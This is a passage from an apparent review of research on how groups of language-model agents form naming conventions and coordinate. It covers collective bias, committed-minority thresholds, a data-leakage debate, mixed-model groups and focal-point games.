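The pattern is clearest with only two names, Q and M. In 40 runs per model, M won every time with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 36 times with Llama 2 and 26 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two Llama 3 groups would almost certainly settle on the same name. Two Claude groups would do so only about 0.65² + 0.35² ≈ 55% of the time, only slightly more often than two teams of drivers trained by self-play would choose the same side of the road. Claude's result is also weak evidence of any preference, since 40 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

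The preference also depends on the names. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24.

### How a group can favour a name that its members do not

Without memory, Llama 3.1 chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues recorded the model's choices after different histories to see where the group's preference came from. The model repeated the name about 99% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's name about 97% of the time after a mismatch.

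This rule alone would never produce agreement, because two players who both switch after a mismatch merely swap names. With two meetings to consider, however, Llama 3.1 did not always switch, and it treated the two names differently:

- An agent that had matched on M and then met a partner who said Q stuck with M 16% of the time. In the reverse situation, it stuck with Q only 6% of the time.
- An agent that had failed to match twice, with a different name each time, copied its latest partner's name 85% of the time if that name was M and 45% if it was Q.

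By the third meeting, agents chose M 56% of the time. From then on, M was more likely to lead to a match, which made agents more likely to repeat it. An accidental code in Hanabi grows in a similar way, but its direction depends on chance, whereas every Llama 3.1 group drifts towards M because the bias is part of the model. In the terms used for the lever game, the model's policy is not equivariant, because swapping the names in its history does not simply swap the names in its response.

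Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. The agents are unbiased only in that they have no preference when their memory is empty. A single agent does show the preference when given certain histories, but a test of its first choice would not detect it.

Groups are not guaranteed to agree for every pair of names, either. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulates much longer games using choice probabilities extracted from four language models. With some pairs of words, the simulated groups had not agreed after 100,000 rounds.

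### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

To test how stable a convention is, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with matches on one name. They then introduced a committed minority, agents that always said the other name whatever happened. The table shows how many committed agents it took to make the whole group switch:

| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
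| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Claude's threshold was the closest to this, while Llama 2 agents gave up M only when most of the group was committed to another name. The Llama 3 figures are not quite comparable with the others because those agents remembered only three meetings, which probably made them easier to sway, and the researchers ran each test only three times.

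Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the name Q even without any committed agents. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone says Q, but these agents do not reliably play a best response.

### Do the models merely recognise the experiment?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might be reproducing a result from their training data. When the two researchers showed models the prompt and asked about it, the models identified it as a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid agreement. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that agreement is trivial if agents keep the last name that worked.

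In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models had predicted agreement between two players, not within a group. When asked directly, every model they tested assumed it was facing a single opponent. Sticking to the first successful name is sensible with one partner, but it would prevent a group from agreeing because different pairs start with different names. If the models were acting out a known result, they should also have ignored committed minorities, and Llama 3.1 should not have abandoned an established name.

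The reply makes a good case that the models respond to what happens in the game. It does not show that training text has no influence on their habits of repeating and copying, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that it may have some. Whether the agents are compatible depends less on where these habits come from than on whether all the agents share them.

Another concern is that agents can agree on a name because they all see the list in the same order. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game with newer open-weight models, again with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five meetings. At first, all the agents saw the names in the same order, and they seemed to agree through a shared preference instead of adjusting to each other. When each agent got its own random order, agents using seven of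 the eight models still agreed, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Those using the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so their results do not depend on a shared order.

### Mixing models in one group

Agents from different developers may have different habits. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, put eight copies each of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family in one group. In their version of the game, one agent says a name at each meeting and the other adds it to its memory, which holds 20 names. The agents earn no points and are not prompted to agree. Each model started with its memory full of its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja".

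In all seven model families tested, the group most often adopted the strongest model's label. With only two models and two labels, the pair adopted the larger model's label in 67% of runs for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5.

Minegishi and colleagues explain this by giving each model a weight w, which measures how strongly it favours the most common label in its memory. If xₖ is the share of label k in what the group says, then

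dxₖ/dτ = xₖ(wₖxₖ − Σ wₗxₗ²),

where one unit of τ is roughly the time it takes to replace an agent's whole memory. The fitted weights for the three Gemma 4 models were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from largest to smallest. If each label starts with a third of the group, the largest model's label initially grows at a rate of 13% per unit of time and the medium one's at 5%, while the smallest one's shrinks at 18%.

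The same equation describes a population playing a matching game in which a match on label k has payoff wₖ. A stronger model's influence therefore works like a higher payoff for its label, although no label is better than another. With only the largest and smallest Gemma models, the larger one's label would grow whenever its share was above 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or 42%. Real runs are noisier, so the group sometimes settles on the weaker model's label.

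When Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of similar size from two developers, the groups still agreed on a label, but which one they chose was largely due to chance. They settled on the three labels in 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, so no model clearly dominated.

*KoAGE* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a less artificial task, where groups coin Korean words for unfamiliar things. Groups of four different models produced a shared word in 31 of 32 sessions, about as often as the best single-model groups. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash together proposed 25 of these words. The standard for success was low, since only two agents had to report the same word afterwards.

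### Meeting without time to agree

A group can build a convention over many meetings, but two unfamiliar agents may have only one. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether focal points are enough in that case. They gave language models multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment, where the aim was to choose the same answer as a stranger. If mⱼ of n players choose option j, the probability that two randomly chosen players match is

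Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For example, if ten players split six to four, this is (30 + 12)/90, or 47%.

When told to coordinate, the main group of models (from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families) did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families. The mixed group's results rose to human level or above when the prompt asked for the answer most culturally relevant to people. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the order was random.

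Hayler and colleagues also had five models from different developers write programs to play on their behalf. In the cat-and-dog game, the programs averaged 9.8 points with themselves, 2.4 with another program by the same model and −0.5 with programs by other models. Many programs used alphabetical order to give the light a meaning, while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which led to the opposite code. The alphabetical order of the animals also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

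Repeating the game gives players a chance to establish a code. In a version with ten rounds, revealing the answer every time guarantees 50 points and a perfect code earns 100. When the models chose each move themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. But programs written by different models averaged only 25 together, half of what they would have scored by revealing the answer every time. The shared text of coordination principles led Grok and GPT-5.2 to reveal the answer in every round, so they scored exactly 50 and never developed a code.

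Programs written by different models did better in a repeated lever game, where players try to choose the same one of five levers in each of ten rounds. As in Other-Play, each player sees the levers numbered in its own random order, so the players have to build on their first match. The programs averaged about 5.5 matches with programs by other models, compared with 4.6 with themselves.
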